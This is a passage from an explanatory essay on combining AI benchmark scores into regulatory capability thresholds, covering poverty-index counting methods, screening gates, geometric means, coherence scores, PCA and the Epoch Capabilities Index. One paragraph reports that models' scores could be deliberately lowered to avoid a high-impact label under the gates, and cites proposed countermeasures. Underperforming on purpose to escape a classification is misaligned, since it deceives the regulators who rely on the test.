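and the person is poor if $c_i$ is at least $k$.

*Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis* (Alkire, Foster and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the method with four people and four equally weighted dimensions. The four possible deprivations are an income below 500, less than five years of schooling, malnutrition, and no access to improved sanitation.

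| Person | Income | Years of schooling | Malnourished | Improved sanitation | Deprivation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 14 | No | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 13 | No | No | 0.5 |
| 3 | 400 | 3 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 4 | 800 | 1 | No | Yes | 0.25 |

Three of the four people are poor if one deprivation is enough, two if $k$ is 0.5, and only one if poverty requires all four deprivations. Alkire and colleagues warn that results at both extremes depend heavily on which dimensions are included. In many real populations, a very large share of people also count as poor under the "any" rule and hardly anyone does under the "all" rule, so they favour a cutoff in between.

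The GPAI protocol fits the same formula. With four equally weighted dimensions, requiring three passes is the same as disqualifying a model that fails two, so $k$ is again 0.5. Weighting could also solve the problem with the six scales. Alkire and colleagues recommend choosing dimensions that are roughly equal in importance, or grouping them into categories that are. Burden and colleagues' four dimensions could keep a quarter of the weight each, with an eighth for each half of a divided dimension. A model that passed only the language and reasoning scales would then have half the total weight, instead of two-thirds of the votes. The weights would also let a model reach three-quarters through some new combinations, such as attention, conceptualisation, one language scale and one reasoning scale.

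The weights in the Alkire-Foster method only determine which combinations of failures are enough to count a person as poor, whereas those in a weighted sum set how many points in one dimension make up for a point lost in another. Improvement above a cut-off changes nothing, so Person 4 would have the same deprivation score with an income of 8,000. The method therefore works with data that can only be put in order, such as grades. If a dimension has a weight of at least $k$, failing it is enough by itself, so the dimension acts as a gate.

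After identifying who is poor, the method also counts how many deprivations they have. Half of the four people are poor when $k$ is 0.5, and those two are deprived in 75% of the dimensions on average. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.375, which Alkire and colleagues call the adjusted headcount ratio. If person 3 gained access to sanitation, the share of poor people would still be half, but the adjusted ratio would fall to 0.3125. If a regulator published only which models qualified, the list would not show this kind of change.

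Permanyer and Riffe object in *Multidimensional poverty measurement* that adding up deprivations is too simple a rule to respond to interactions between dimensions. The same objection applies to AI. A system that can plan a month of work but forgets the plan overnight gains little from its planning ability, so passing both the planning and memory tests may be worth far more than passing either one. No set of fixed weights can express this, because planning adds the same amount to the score whether or not the system passes the memory test.

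### Testing indicators for redundancy

Poverty researchers also check whether two indicators mostly pick out the same people. Alkire, Foster and colleagues, in *Data and Analysis*, a chapter of the same book, propose dividing the share of people deprived in both by the smaller of the two separate shares:

$$R^0 = \frac{P(\text{deprived in both})}{\min\{P(\text{deprived in A}),\, P(\text{deprived in B})\}}$$

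An overlap of 0.8 means that 80% of people with the rarer deprivation also have the other one. The chapter compares two measures of education, completed years of schooling and children's school attendance. In Mozambique, 38% of people were deprived in schooling, 31% in attendance and 16% in both, for an overlap of 53%. In Bangladesh, the figures were 20%, 15% and 6%, for an overlap of 38%. The correlations were almost identical, at 0.199 and 0.196. Alkire and colleagues prefer overlap as a more direct measure of redundancy, because correlation also depends on how common each deprivation is.

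But the overlap measure depends on that too. Two unrelated deprivations will overlap by chance, and the expected value of $R^0$ is then the share of people with the more common one, which is 38% in Mozambique and 20% in Bangladesh. The observed overlap is about 1.4 times the chance level in Mozambique and 1.9 times in Bangladesh, so by this comparison the two measures are more closely linked in Bangladesh, even though $R^0$ is lower there.

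Cooking fuel in Mozambique is a more extreme case. Its overlap with schooling, attendance and water is above 99%, but its correlation with each is between 0.11 and 0.20. We would expect this if nearly everyone lacked clean fuel. The indicator would then add one deprivation to almost every person's count and do little to distinguish between people, but the high overlap would not mean that it measures the same thing as schooling.

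The same would happen with an AI benchmark that almost every system passes. If 99% of systems passed the reading test, about 99% of those that passed mathematics would also pass reading, even if the two skills were unrelated. In the six-test example, half of all systems pass each test, and 86% of those that pass one coding test also pass the other, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The gap between the two figures is better evidence of a shared ability than the 86% alone. Ballon (2023), in *Statistical issues in multidimensional poverty measurement*, recommends combining measures of overlap with measures of correlation, and accounting for the highest and lowest values that each can have.

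An assessor can keep two indicators even if they overlap heavily. Alkire and colleagues would keep both if both matter for policy, or if one deprivation tends to disappear before the other. An assessor might keep both coding tests for the second reason, if new models usually learned to write code long before they could repair it.

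## Gates and averages that penalise a weak dimension

Under a sum or a count, the system in the six-test example can make up for its memory score of 20 with its programming. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the verdict is for. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, accepts such trade-offs in an index that only describes a system, but not where the intended use has a bottleneck or a red line. In one of Reynolds's examples, a law firm wants AI to draft research memos, and a high score for quantitative reasoning does not make up for citing a case that nobody can find.

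A bottleneck is a fact about how a task works, whereas a red line is a choice about values. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes a task with a bottleneck, in which the agent programs a machine tool to cut a part. If the grading software finds that the tool would collide with or gouge the workpiece, the agent scores zero, however closely the simulated part matches the reference shape. Otherwise, 70% of the score depends on how much of the surface lies within 0.3 mm of the reference, and 30% on how much lies within 2 mm. The law firm's red line is different. The firm can use evidence to learn how often a system invents citations but, as Reynolds points out, not to determine which errors it should refuse to trade for other gains.

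Neither argument applies to every weakness. A system with no long-term memory can still translate a contract, so an assessor who made memory a condition for being "general-purpose" would have to explain why.

### Screening gates

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest using screening gates to decide which models have high-impact capabilities under the AI Act. Their full assessment has six benchmarks. Two of these, subsets of SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, are probably the most expensive because the model has to work through software and machine-learning projects. The researchers would therefore test in three steps:

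1. The model takes MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each. A score below 65% ends the assessment.
2. It takes GPQA-diamond, whose questions can occupy a human expert for more than half an hour, and MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems. A score below 40% on the first or 45% on the second ends the assessment.
3. It takes the remaining benchmarks, and the assessor combines all the results into one score and compares it with a threshold.

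Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the percentages as illustrative. Most developers run MMLU-Pro anyway, so the first step adds little cost.

The study gives results for 33 models on the three gate tests and HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, so GPT-4o's combined score is the final threshold. Readers can therefore check whether the gates would have stopped any model that deserved to qualify.

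| Result | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Stopped by MMLU-Pro | 19 |
| Stopped by GPQA-diamond or MATH-level-5 | 3 |
| Passed the gates, but fell below the final threshold | 2 |
| Passed the gates and reached the final threshold | 9 |

No model that reached the final threshold failed a gate, and 22 of the 33 could have skipped the last step. The wording of the second step is not entirely clear about whether a model must fail one test or both to be stopped there. If it must fail both, only Llama-3.1-70B is stopped, while Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3 Opus continue but fall short of the final threshold.

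Cheap tests can stand in for a full assessment because the scores are correlated. Suppose scores are normally distributed, a quarter of systems would pass the full assessment, and a cheap test eliminates the lower-scoring half. If the two tests correlate at 0.9, the cheap one wrongly eliminates about 2% of the systems that would have passed. This rises to 24% at a correlation of 0.5 and to half at zero. An assessor in the six-test example could therefore use the mathematics test to screen for coding ability, but not for memory.

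Even when scores are correlated across a group, a gate can exclude an unusual system. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 74% on MMLU-Pro. With the same results on the other three tests, it could have scored as low as 15% and still reached the final threshold, but the gate would have excluded it. A model that specialised in mathematics and code might have such a profile, although none of the 33 models does.

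Gates can also make it easier to avoid a label. The top model in the table, o3-mini, scored 79% on MMLU-Pro. A score of 64% would have ended the assessment at the first step, although even a zero on that test would have left the model just above the final threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognise that developers may deliberately lower their models' scores. They would forbid developers from training on the test questions to do this, and if a regulator got a substantially better result with the same method, the regulator's result would count. They also expect a poor score to damage the developer's reputation.

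Unintentional errors are harder to notice when testing stops early. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 50% on MMLU-Pro because it kept reaching its output limit before answering. Passing a gate by a narrow margin is also risky. GPT-4o cleared the mathematics gate by 2.6 points and the GPQA gate by 3.9. In one robustness test, Hobbhahn and colleagues add random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which they consider large. With errors of that size, GPT-4o would fail at least one gate about a fifth of the time. Lower gates would reduce this risk, but more models would need the full assessment.

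The percentages also go out of date. Four leading models from 2025 scored between 83% and 92% on GPQA-diamond, according to figures reproduced in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, so all four would pass a gate set at 40%. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks and thresholds every six months.

### Requirement gates

Some protocols for businesses apply requirement gates first and score only the systems that pass. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, propose one for banks and similar firms that are choosing software to build and run AI agents. Their gates include correct authorisation, complete audit records, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents, and a minimum level of reliability. If $G_k(v)$ is 1 when platform $v$ passes gate $k$, the firm chooses

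$$v^{*} = \underset{v:\; G_k(v)=1 \text{ for all } k}{\arg\max}\; \sum_d w_d\, x_{v,d}$$

The selected platform is the one with the highest weighted score among those that pass every gate and meet the limits on cost and delay. The gates are not part of the weighted sum, so good planning can't make up for poor authorisation.

The researchers have not yet run this protocol. They designed it after a bank's panel watched demonstrations of ten platforms and scored each on nine dimensions. Eight of the nine correlated with the total at 0.93 or more, although they covered things as different as memory and support for common technical standards. The researchers suspect the panel was largely rating its overall impression of each demonstration. Gates based on the same demonstrations would have had the same problem, so the protocol requires repeated test runs, stored records of every action and simulated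 attacks.

*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) sets two thresholds for each measure when a firm is considering AI for a particular job. A system that misses the lower threshold on any measure is rejected. One that reaches every lower threshold but misses a higher one can operate with extra controls, such as closer review. One that reaches every higher threshold can expand without those controls. The rule uses the pessimistic end of each confidence interval to allow for sampling error.

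The same three researchers tried the thresholds on credit memos at a global bank, using scores without confidence intervals. One measure was the share of mandatory policy items that a checking step correctly identified, with thresholds of 75% and 80%. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 80% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 95%. A system had to exceed the higher threshold to avoid extra controls, so Gemini needed them, even though it made up less information and cited its sources more accurately than Llama. Ali and colleagues consider the distinction meaningless without a confidence interval, and say the bank should have graded more items.

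Ali and colleagues also warn that rejections rise with the number of gated measures, and they would gate only measures linked to a serious harm. The rise follows from the rule and is not a result from the pilot. If a suitable system has a 5% chance of failing each gate through bad luck, and the errors are independent, six gates will reject it 26% of the time and twenty will reject it 64%.

Adding a second copy of a test gives the ability it measures more weight in an average or a count, but adding a second copy of a gate changes nothing, because any system that passes one passes both. If the gates use two different tests of the same ability, however, a suitable system has an extra chance to fail through bad luck. An assessor can avoid this by averaging the tests of each ability and applying a single gate to the average.

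### When a gate also enters the score

A gate no longer protects against double counting if the assessor also includes its result in the total. Suppose an assessor in the six-test example requires at least 60 for writing code, then averages all six scores as before. The system passes the gate with 80, and its mean is still 60.5. But every system that passes has at least 60 on that test, which guarantees it 10 points of the mean. These 10 points can't affect how the admitted systems rank, because they all have them. They do count towards a fixed pass mark of 60, so every admitted system already has a sixth of what it needs.

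The simplest remedy is to leave the gated test out of the score. The mean of the other five tests is 56.6, so the system now fails. However, the score no longer distinguishes a system that writes code barely well enough from one that does it perfectly. The remedy is also incomplete in this example, because the code-repair and mathematics tests correlate at 0.9 with the gated test and together have two-fifths of the weight. Much the same ability therefore still counts both at the gate and in the score. The framework for agent platforms has a milder version of this problem, because it uses complete audit records as a gate and one of its nine scored dimensions covers tools for monitoring and explaining behaviour.

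Alternatively, the assessor can score only the points above the minimum. The system has 20 of the 40 possible points above the gate, which becomes 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, and its mean is 55.5. This still rewards excellence in coding without giving credit for the minimum twice. But rescaling 40 points to 100 makes each point above the gate count 2.5 times as much as a point on any other test.

*EnterpriseVal* uses a form of this second method to rank systems. If $m$ is a system's result on a measure where higher is better, its score is

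$$\nu = \frac{m - \text{lower threshold}}{\text{higher threshold} - \text{lower threshold}}$$

up to a maximum of 3. In the credit-memo pilot, the thresholds for accurate citation were 65% and 70%. Gemini 2.5 scored 88%, or 4.6 on the new scale, which the cap reduced to 3. The cap stops one outstanding result from hiding a weak one. But the unit is the distance between the two thresholds, so thresholds that are close together give each percentage point more influence.

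An assessor can usually accept the overlap when a gate is used only for screening. In the procedure for high-impact capabilities, MMLU-Pro is both a gate and part of the final score, but the gate changes no verdict among the 33 models. It only rules out, with less testing, models that would also have failed on the final score. An assessor can check whether a gate only screens by giving some of the rejected systems the full assessment. If any of them reach the final threshold, the gate is acting as a requirement, and the assessor needs to justify it as one.

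Real scoring systems often combine the two roles. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that examines records of an agent's actions for failures. It calculates a weighted average in which critical measures have a weight of 3, important ones 2 and minor ones 1. The final score is this average or the lowest critical score, whichever is smaller:

$$S = \min\left(\min_{c\,\in\,\text{critical}} S_c,\; \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

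A low critical score caps the final score, however high the other scores are. But when the critical scores are high, their weights help to hide other failures. For example, if two critical measures score 90, and two important measures and one minor one score 50, the final score is 72. It would be 50 if the critical measures served only as a ceiling. AgentPex treats the measure of whether the agent produced the right outcome differently. This measure has a weight of 1 unless the outcome is wrong, for instance because the agent made a booking it should have refused, in which case it becomes critical. It can therefore raise a score only a little but lower it a lot, as a requirement gate should.

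*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) also uses some measures twice. It rates how well developers have engineered an agent for safety and reliability, not how capable it is. Nine of its 40 measures are gates, and these nine also have about 37% of the weight among the 31 measures that always count where they apply. When Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 published agents, the gates, not the weights, determined the levels. The double counting therefore didn't affect those results, but it could matter for agents that pass the gates comfortably.

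### Geometric and harmonic means

A gate has no effect on a system just above the minimum and eliminates one just below it. Some averages apply the penalty gradually instead. The geometric mean multiplies the $n$ scores together and takes the $n$th root, while the harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal:

$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i\right)^{1/n}, \qquad H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i}$$

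Both averages equal the ordinary mean when all the scores are the same, and fall below it when the scores differ. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, gives an example with scores for following instructions, consistency and plausibility. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have an ordinary mean of 0.6, as do scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05, but the geometric mean is 0.6 for the first set and 0.335 for the second.

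In the six-test example, the system passes with an ordinary mean of 60.5 but fails with a geometric mean of 54.5 or a harmonic mean of 46.9. It would also fail a requirement gate of 30 for memory, whatever its other scores.

Multiplying scores makes sense when a job needs every ability. Suppose the six scores were the chances of completing six independent steps, all of which have to succeed. The whole job would succeed 2.6% of the time, the same as if each step had a 54.5% chance. If each step instead had a 60.5% chance, the ordinary mean of the six scores, the job would succeed 4.9% of the time, so using that mean makes the system look almost twice as reliable as it is. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose system, because few jobs need all its abilities at once.

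Under a geometric mean, improving a weak score helps more than improving a strong one. Raising the memory score from 20 to 21 adds about 0.45 points, while raising the coding score from 80 to 81 adds 0.11. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses a weighted geometric mean for its overall index and shows that the gain from improving a dimension is proportional to its weight divided by its current score. *VAHBench* prefers a geometric mean to taking the lowest score, because the lowest score doesn't change when other dimensions improve.

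A zero in any dimension makes the Kardashev-style index zero, even if the system is perfect in all the others. Assessors can avoid this by replacing very low scores with a small positive number, called a floor, but the result may then depend heavily on the floor. It can also depend on how they convert measurements into scores. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI, scores each organisation on three measures. On any measure where the organisations differ, the worst gets 0, which the index replaces with a floor of one-billionth. An organisation that came last on one measure and first on the other two would have a geometric mean of 0.001, even if it was last by only a small margin.

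### Averaging over degrees of strictness

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati avoids choosing one average by combining a range of them. The measure uses the generalised mean, in which an exponent $p$ determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary mean, and when $p$ is −1, it is the harmonic mean. The formula doesn't work at exactly 0, but as $p$ approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates the curve from −1 to 1 and takes its average height, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of the range:

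$$\text{Coherence} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\, dp$$

A system's curve drops as $p$ falls if its scores are uneven, and stays flat, with no penalty, if its scores are equal in every dimension. For the six-test example, the curve drops from 60.5 to 46.9 and the coherence score is 54.2.

The effect is much larger on the ten scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 in *A Definition of AGI*. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the total in the earlier table.) GPT-5 falls mainly because it scored zero for storing new memories. The floor is only one-millionth of full marks, so GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% and its harmonic mean rounds to zero.

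Fourati acknowledges the objection that near-zero scores can dominate strict averages and erase real but uneven progress, and responds by limiting $p$ to a moderate range and including lenient averages as well as strict ones. This prevents a collapse, since GPT-5 would keep a coherence score of about 22% even if the floor were reduced to zero. But the strict half of the range adds almost nothing to the score, so GPT-5's 24% is roughly half of its average over the lenient half.

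The score also remains very sensitive near zero. If GPT-5's memory-storage score rose from 0 to 1%, its ordinary mean would rise by a tenth of a point, but its coherence score would rise from 24% to about 36%. Raising the floor to 1% would increase the coherence score by the same amount without any change in the model. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary mean would be 61%, only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its coherence score would be about 55%, up from 24%.

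This sensitivity would be reasonable if a zero meant that a system had no trace of an ability, but here it may only mean that the system missed the pass marks. Fourati also recalculates the scores inside each dimension with geometric means, and GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% because the model scored zero on the one-point adaptation subtest. With a floor of 1%, the reasoning score would be 48%. Fourati takes results like the 19% as evidence that even a coherence score of 24% is optimistic, but they also show how much the scores depend on the floor.

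As further support, Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and that these results are closer to the model's coherence score than to its ordinary mean. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are not on the same scale, and a different floor would have doubled the gap between them.

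Fourati also applies the measure to the scores of four leading 2025 models on 17 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had an ordinary mean of 58% and a harmonic mean of 11%. Its score of 1% on MathArena Apex, a collection of very hard contest problems, accounts for 63% of the sum of reciprocals that determines the harmonic mean. Yet GPT-5.1 scored 94% on AIME 2025, another mathematics contest, so the low score reflects the extreme difficulty of one test rather than a general weakness in mathematics. Unless the tests are similarly difficult, an average that penalises low scores will penalise a system for taking a hard test in a subject it knows well.

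### Overlap under a stricter average

Stricter averages reduce compensation between dimensions, but they don't correct for overlap. The geometric mean is an ordinary mean of logarithms, converted back to the original scale, so three related tests out of six still have half the weight. If the assessor in the six-test example replaces the two coding tests and mathematics with their average, the results change as follows:

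| Rule | Six separate tests | First three merged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 60.5 | 51.9 |
| Geometric mean | 54.5 | 45.7 |
| Harmonic mean | 46.9 | 39.2 |
| Coherence measure | 54.2 | 45.6 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 20 |

Merging the tests lowers the geometric mean by 16%, slightly more than the 14% fall in the ordinary mean. Only the lowest score is unaffected, for the same reason that a duplicate gate has no effect. Fourati treats each of the 17 benchmarks as an independent capability, although they include two mathematics contests and two tests of coding agents.

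Stricter averages can also magnify the effect of counting a shared weakness more than once. Suppose a system scores 20 on the two coding tests and mathematics, and 80 on the other three tests. Its ordinary mean is 50 and its harmonic mean is 32. If the assessor merges the three related tests into one, the means rise to 65 and 46. Counting one weakness three times therefore lowered the ordinary mean by 23% and the harmonic mean by 30%.

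GPT-4's related zeros for vision and hearing have a similar effect. Counting the two as one dimension would raise its ordinary mean from 27% to 30%, a relative increase of 11%, but its coherence score by about a fifth. An assessor who uses a stricter average therefore has more reason to find out which dimensions overlap before combining them.

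## Estimating one common ability and setting a threshold on it

Assessors who add, count or gate test scores usually treat the correlations between the scores as a complication, but other researchers treat them as evidence. If systems that do well on one test nearly always do well on the rest, the tests may all measure a single underlying ability, much as several thermometers in a room measure one temperature. Averaging the thermometers cancels out much of their individual error without counting the temperature more than once.

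The gain is easy to calculate. Suppose each of $n$ tests reflects one ability plus an independent error, and every pair of tests correlates at $r$. The correlation between the average score and the ability is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{n r}{1 + (n-1)\, r}}$$

When the correlation $r$ between tests is 0.6, a single test's score has a correlation of 0.77 with the common ability, and the average of four tests has a correlation of 0.93. Overlapping tests help an assessor who wants to estimate this one ability.

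Psychologists have reasoned this way about people since 1904. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates two claims they have made about the general factor *g*. The statistical claim is that people who score high on one mental test tend to score high on others, so a single number summarises their scores fairly well. The causal claim is that a single capacity produces this pattern. The statistical claim can be true without the causal one, just as a price index can summarise thousands of prices that have no common cause. A regulator who only wants to rank AI models could rely on the statistical claim alone. But if no single ability causes the scores, the meaning of the number depends on which tests the regulator chose.

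Some evidence suggests that a combined score measures more than performance on the tests that went into it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares its combined score with models' time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. On a logarithmic scale, the combined score accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons, whereas the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 62%. Newer models do better on both measures, so overall progress over time probably explains part of the match.

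### From four benchmarks to a threshold

Hobbhahn and colleagues use a common score of this kind in the last step of their procedure for identifying high-impact capabilities. They start with a table of many models' scores on the same benchmarks and standardise each score $x_i$, using the benchmark's mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$. They then use *principal component analysis* (PCA) to find the weighted sum that varies most from one model to another. This sum is the *first principal component*:

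$$\mathrm{PC1} = \sum_i a_i\, \frac{x_i - m_i}{s_i}, \qquad \sum_i a_i^2 = 1$$

The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone would increase the variation. The weighted sum varies most when the weight goes to tests that rise and fall together, because the differences between models then add up instead of cancelling out. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and each later component does the same.

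In the worked example, which covers 33 models and four benchmarks, the first three components account for 69%, 18% and 6% of the variation. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first as general capability and ignore the others. For fixed means and spreads, the formula reduces to a multiplier for each raw score and a constant:

$$\text{Score} = 2.60\,x_{\text{MMLU-Pro}} + 3.27\,x_{\text{GPQA}} + 2.30\,x_{\text{MATH}} + 1.98\,x_{\text{HumanEval}} - 5.25$$

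with each $x$ between 0 and 1. The table applies it to GPT-4o, the reference model.

| Benchmark | Share of the weight on standardised scores | Multiplier for the raw score | GPT-4o's raw score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.264 | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.251 | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.251 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.233 | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

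The contributions add up to 6.23, and subtracting 5.25 gives a threshold of 0.98, or 0.99 without rounding. This number has no meaning outside this group of models. Their average score is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.7, so GPT-4o is roughly 0.6 standard deviations above the average.

The shares of the weight are nearly equal, as they always are when each test correlates about equally with the others. The multipliers differ more. A point on GPQA-diamond counts 1.65 times as much as a point on HumanEval because the 33 models' scores were more tightly bunched on GPQA-diamond. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, in which the regulator puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and either uses the nearly equal PCA weights or sets weights by its own judgement. They think this would lose very little accuracy and be easier for outsiders to understand.

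Using a reference model fits the wording of the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The regulator also doesn't have to explain what a given score means in practice. But Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the authorities.

GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and was already a poor choice when the study came out. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025, and that HumanEval may have become too easy to separate the best models. The method would work with newer models and harder tests, but both the weights and the threshold would need updating. Krakauer ran a similar analysis on four benchmarks and found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards.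 Four models are far too few to establish a trend, but the drop is a reason not to assume that one generation's weights will suit the next.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

PCA needs a complete table, in which every model has taken every test. That is hard to maintain over several years, because developers stop running benchmarks that have become too easy, and old models never take the new ones. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a common score that tolerates gaps, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues set out the method, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. If $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$ and $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$, the predicted score is

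$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

As with the ADeLe curve, a model should score 50% when its ability equals the difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets the steepness. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty should score 73% if $\alpha_b$ is 1, and 95% if it is 3.

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. Two models that share no tests can still be compared if other models have taken tests from both models' sets. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and includes only models with results on at least four.

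The scores alone don't determine a scale, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets two anchor points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Differences between ability estimates are meaningful within the statistical model, but ratios aren't, so an AI model at 150 isn't 25% more capable than one at 120.

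The index shows how quickly a reference model goes out of date. GPT-4o scores 128.8 in Epoch AI's table, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A threshold at GPT-4o's level would now include Google's Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model that scores 142.4. A threshold at the current leader's level would include too few models, because only the leader would meet it. The lead has also changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The regulator would have to pick a model some way below the top and replace it regularly.

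Wherever the threshold is, some models will score too close to it to be classified reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 would fall 0.03 points short of a threshold of 150, but its 90% confidence interval runs from 148.0 to 152.7. Epoch AI also recalculates every score when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. If the index had legal force, the regulator would need to freeze the scores in each edition, or a company's duties could change because of somebody else's test results.

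Anthropic has adapted the index for safety evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an entry in a set of online notes about the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, describes this use. Another entry, *Epoch AI*, reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The public version and Anthropic's use the same statistical method but different tests, so their scores aren't comparable and a threshold set on one can't be applied to the other.

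Epoch AI justifies using a single number by the high agreement between benchmarks, which have a median rank correlation of 0.73. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't describe everything a model can do. Their predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, and for Google's Gemini models on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a pattern in such differences by applying PCA to the data behind the index. The first component accounts for about half the variation. The second is barely distinguishable from noise, and models score high on it if they are good at computer-based tasks but weak at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all versions of Claude.

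### Separating error from ability

DeepSeek-R1 ranks third from the bottom in Hobbhahn and colleagues' table because of its trouble with the output limit, but it is 11 points above GPT-4o in Epoch AI's table. QwQ-32B-Preview, another low-ranking model, scored 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options should earn about 10%, so its test run was probably faulty too. These two models account for about a fifth of the variance in the first component, so "general capability" in the example partly reflects whether the tests ran properly. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept and call for more careful testing in practice.

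PCA has no separate place for such errors. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that researchers who interpret principal components as abilities are assuming that all the variation in scores comes from abilities. Factor analysis makes a weaker assumption. It describes each score as a mixture of underlying abilities $f_k$ and an error $e_i$ that belongs to that test alone:

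$$x_i = \sum_k L_{ik}\, f_k + e_i$$

where $L_{ik}$ measures how strongly test $i$ reflects ability $k$. If a test has confusing instructions that trip up some models, the error term can absorb the effect, so it doesn't distort the estimates of ability.

Kearns also criticises the usual factor models, because they leave out a model's size. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a factor that seems to be general ability may be little more than a stand-in for the number of parameters. Kearns's *structured capabilities model* keeps the error terms and adds size as an influence on each ability. If $P$ is the number of parameters, then

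$$f_k = w_k \log P + u_k$$

where $w_k$ measures how much ability $k$ grows with size and $u_k$ is the part that size doesn't explain. Kearns also transforms the test scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve along which they rise.

Kearns tried this on 4,395 open models and 19 sets of questions, covering skills such as detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and working out dates. The structured model fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. The structured model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the PCA-based method that Hobbhahn and colleagues drew on.

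Two abilities can correlate only because both grow with size, just as age explains the correlation in the example of the schoolchildren's shoes. A single-factor model would merge them, but the structured model can keep them apart because it includes an equation for size. An assessor concerned with breadth would have good reason to prefer the structured model.

Other results suggest that both a general factor and narrower ones are needed. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used data from more than 4,000 AI systems to compare how often several statistical models rated a correct answer as more likely than an incorrect one. A model with a single general factor did so 90% of the time, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%. The general factor also had a much more stable relationship with model size than the raw scores did. This could mean that it is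 a cleaner measure of ability or, as Kearns suspects, that it largely measures size.

The structured model is less convenient for a regulator because it produces several ability scores, and the regulator would still need a rule for combining them. It also requires parameter counts, which the leading developers often keep secret. Its error terms can only absorb faults specific to one test, so if an AI model keeps reaching its output limit on every test, as DeepSeek-R1 did, the result looks the same as low ability.

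### How a cluster takes over the score

PCA does not prevent double counting, and it can make the problem worse. In the six-test example, the first component gives weights of about 0.58 to writing code, repairing code and mathematics, and zero to reading, planning and memory. This is because the first component is the weighted sum with the largest variance, among weights whose squares add up to 1. Its variance is 2.8, compared with 1.9 for equal weights on all six tests and 1 for putting all the weight on memory.

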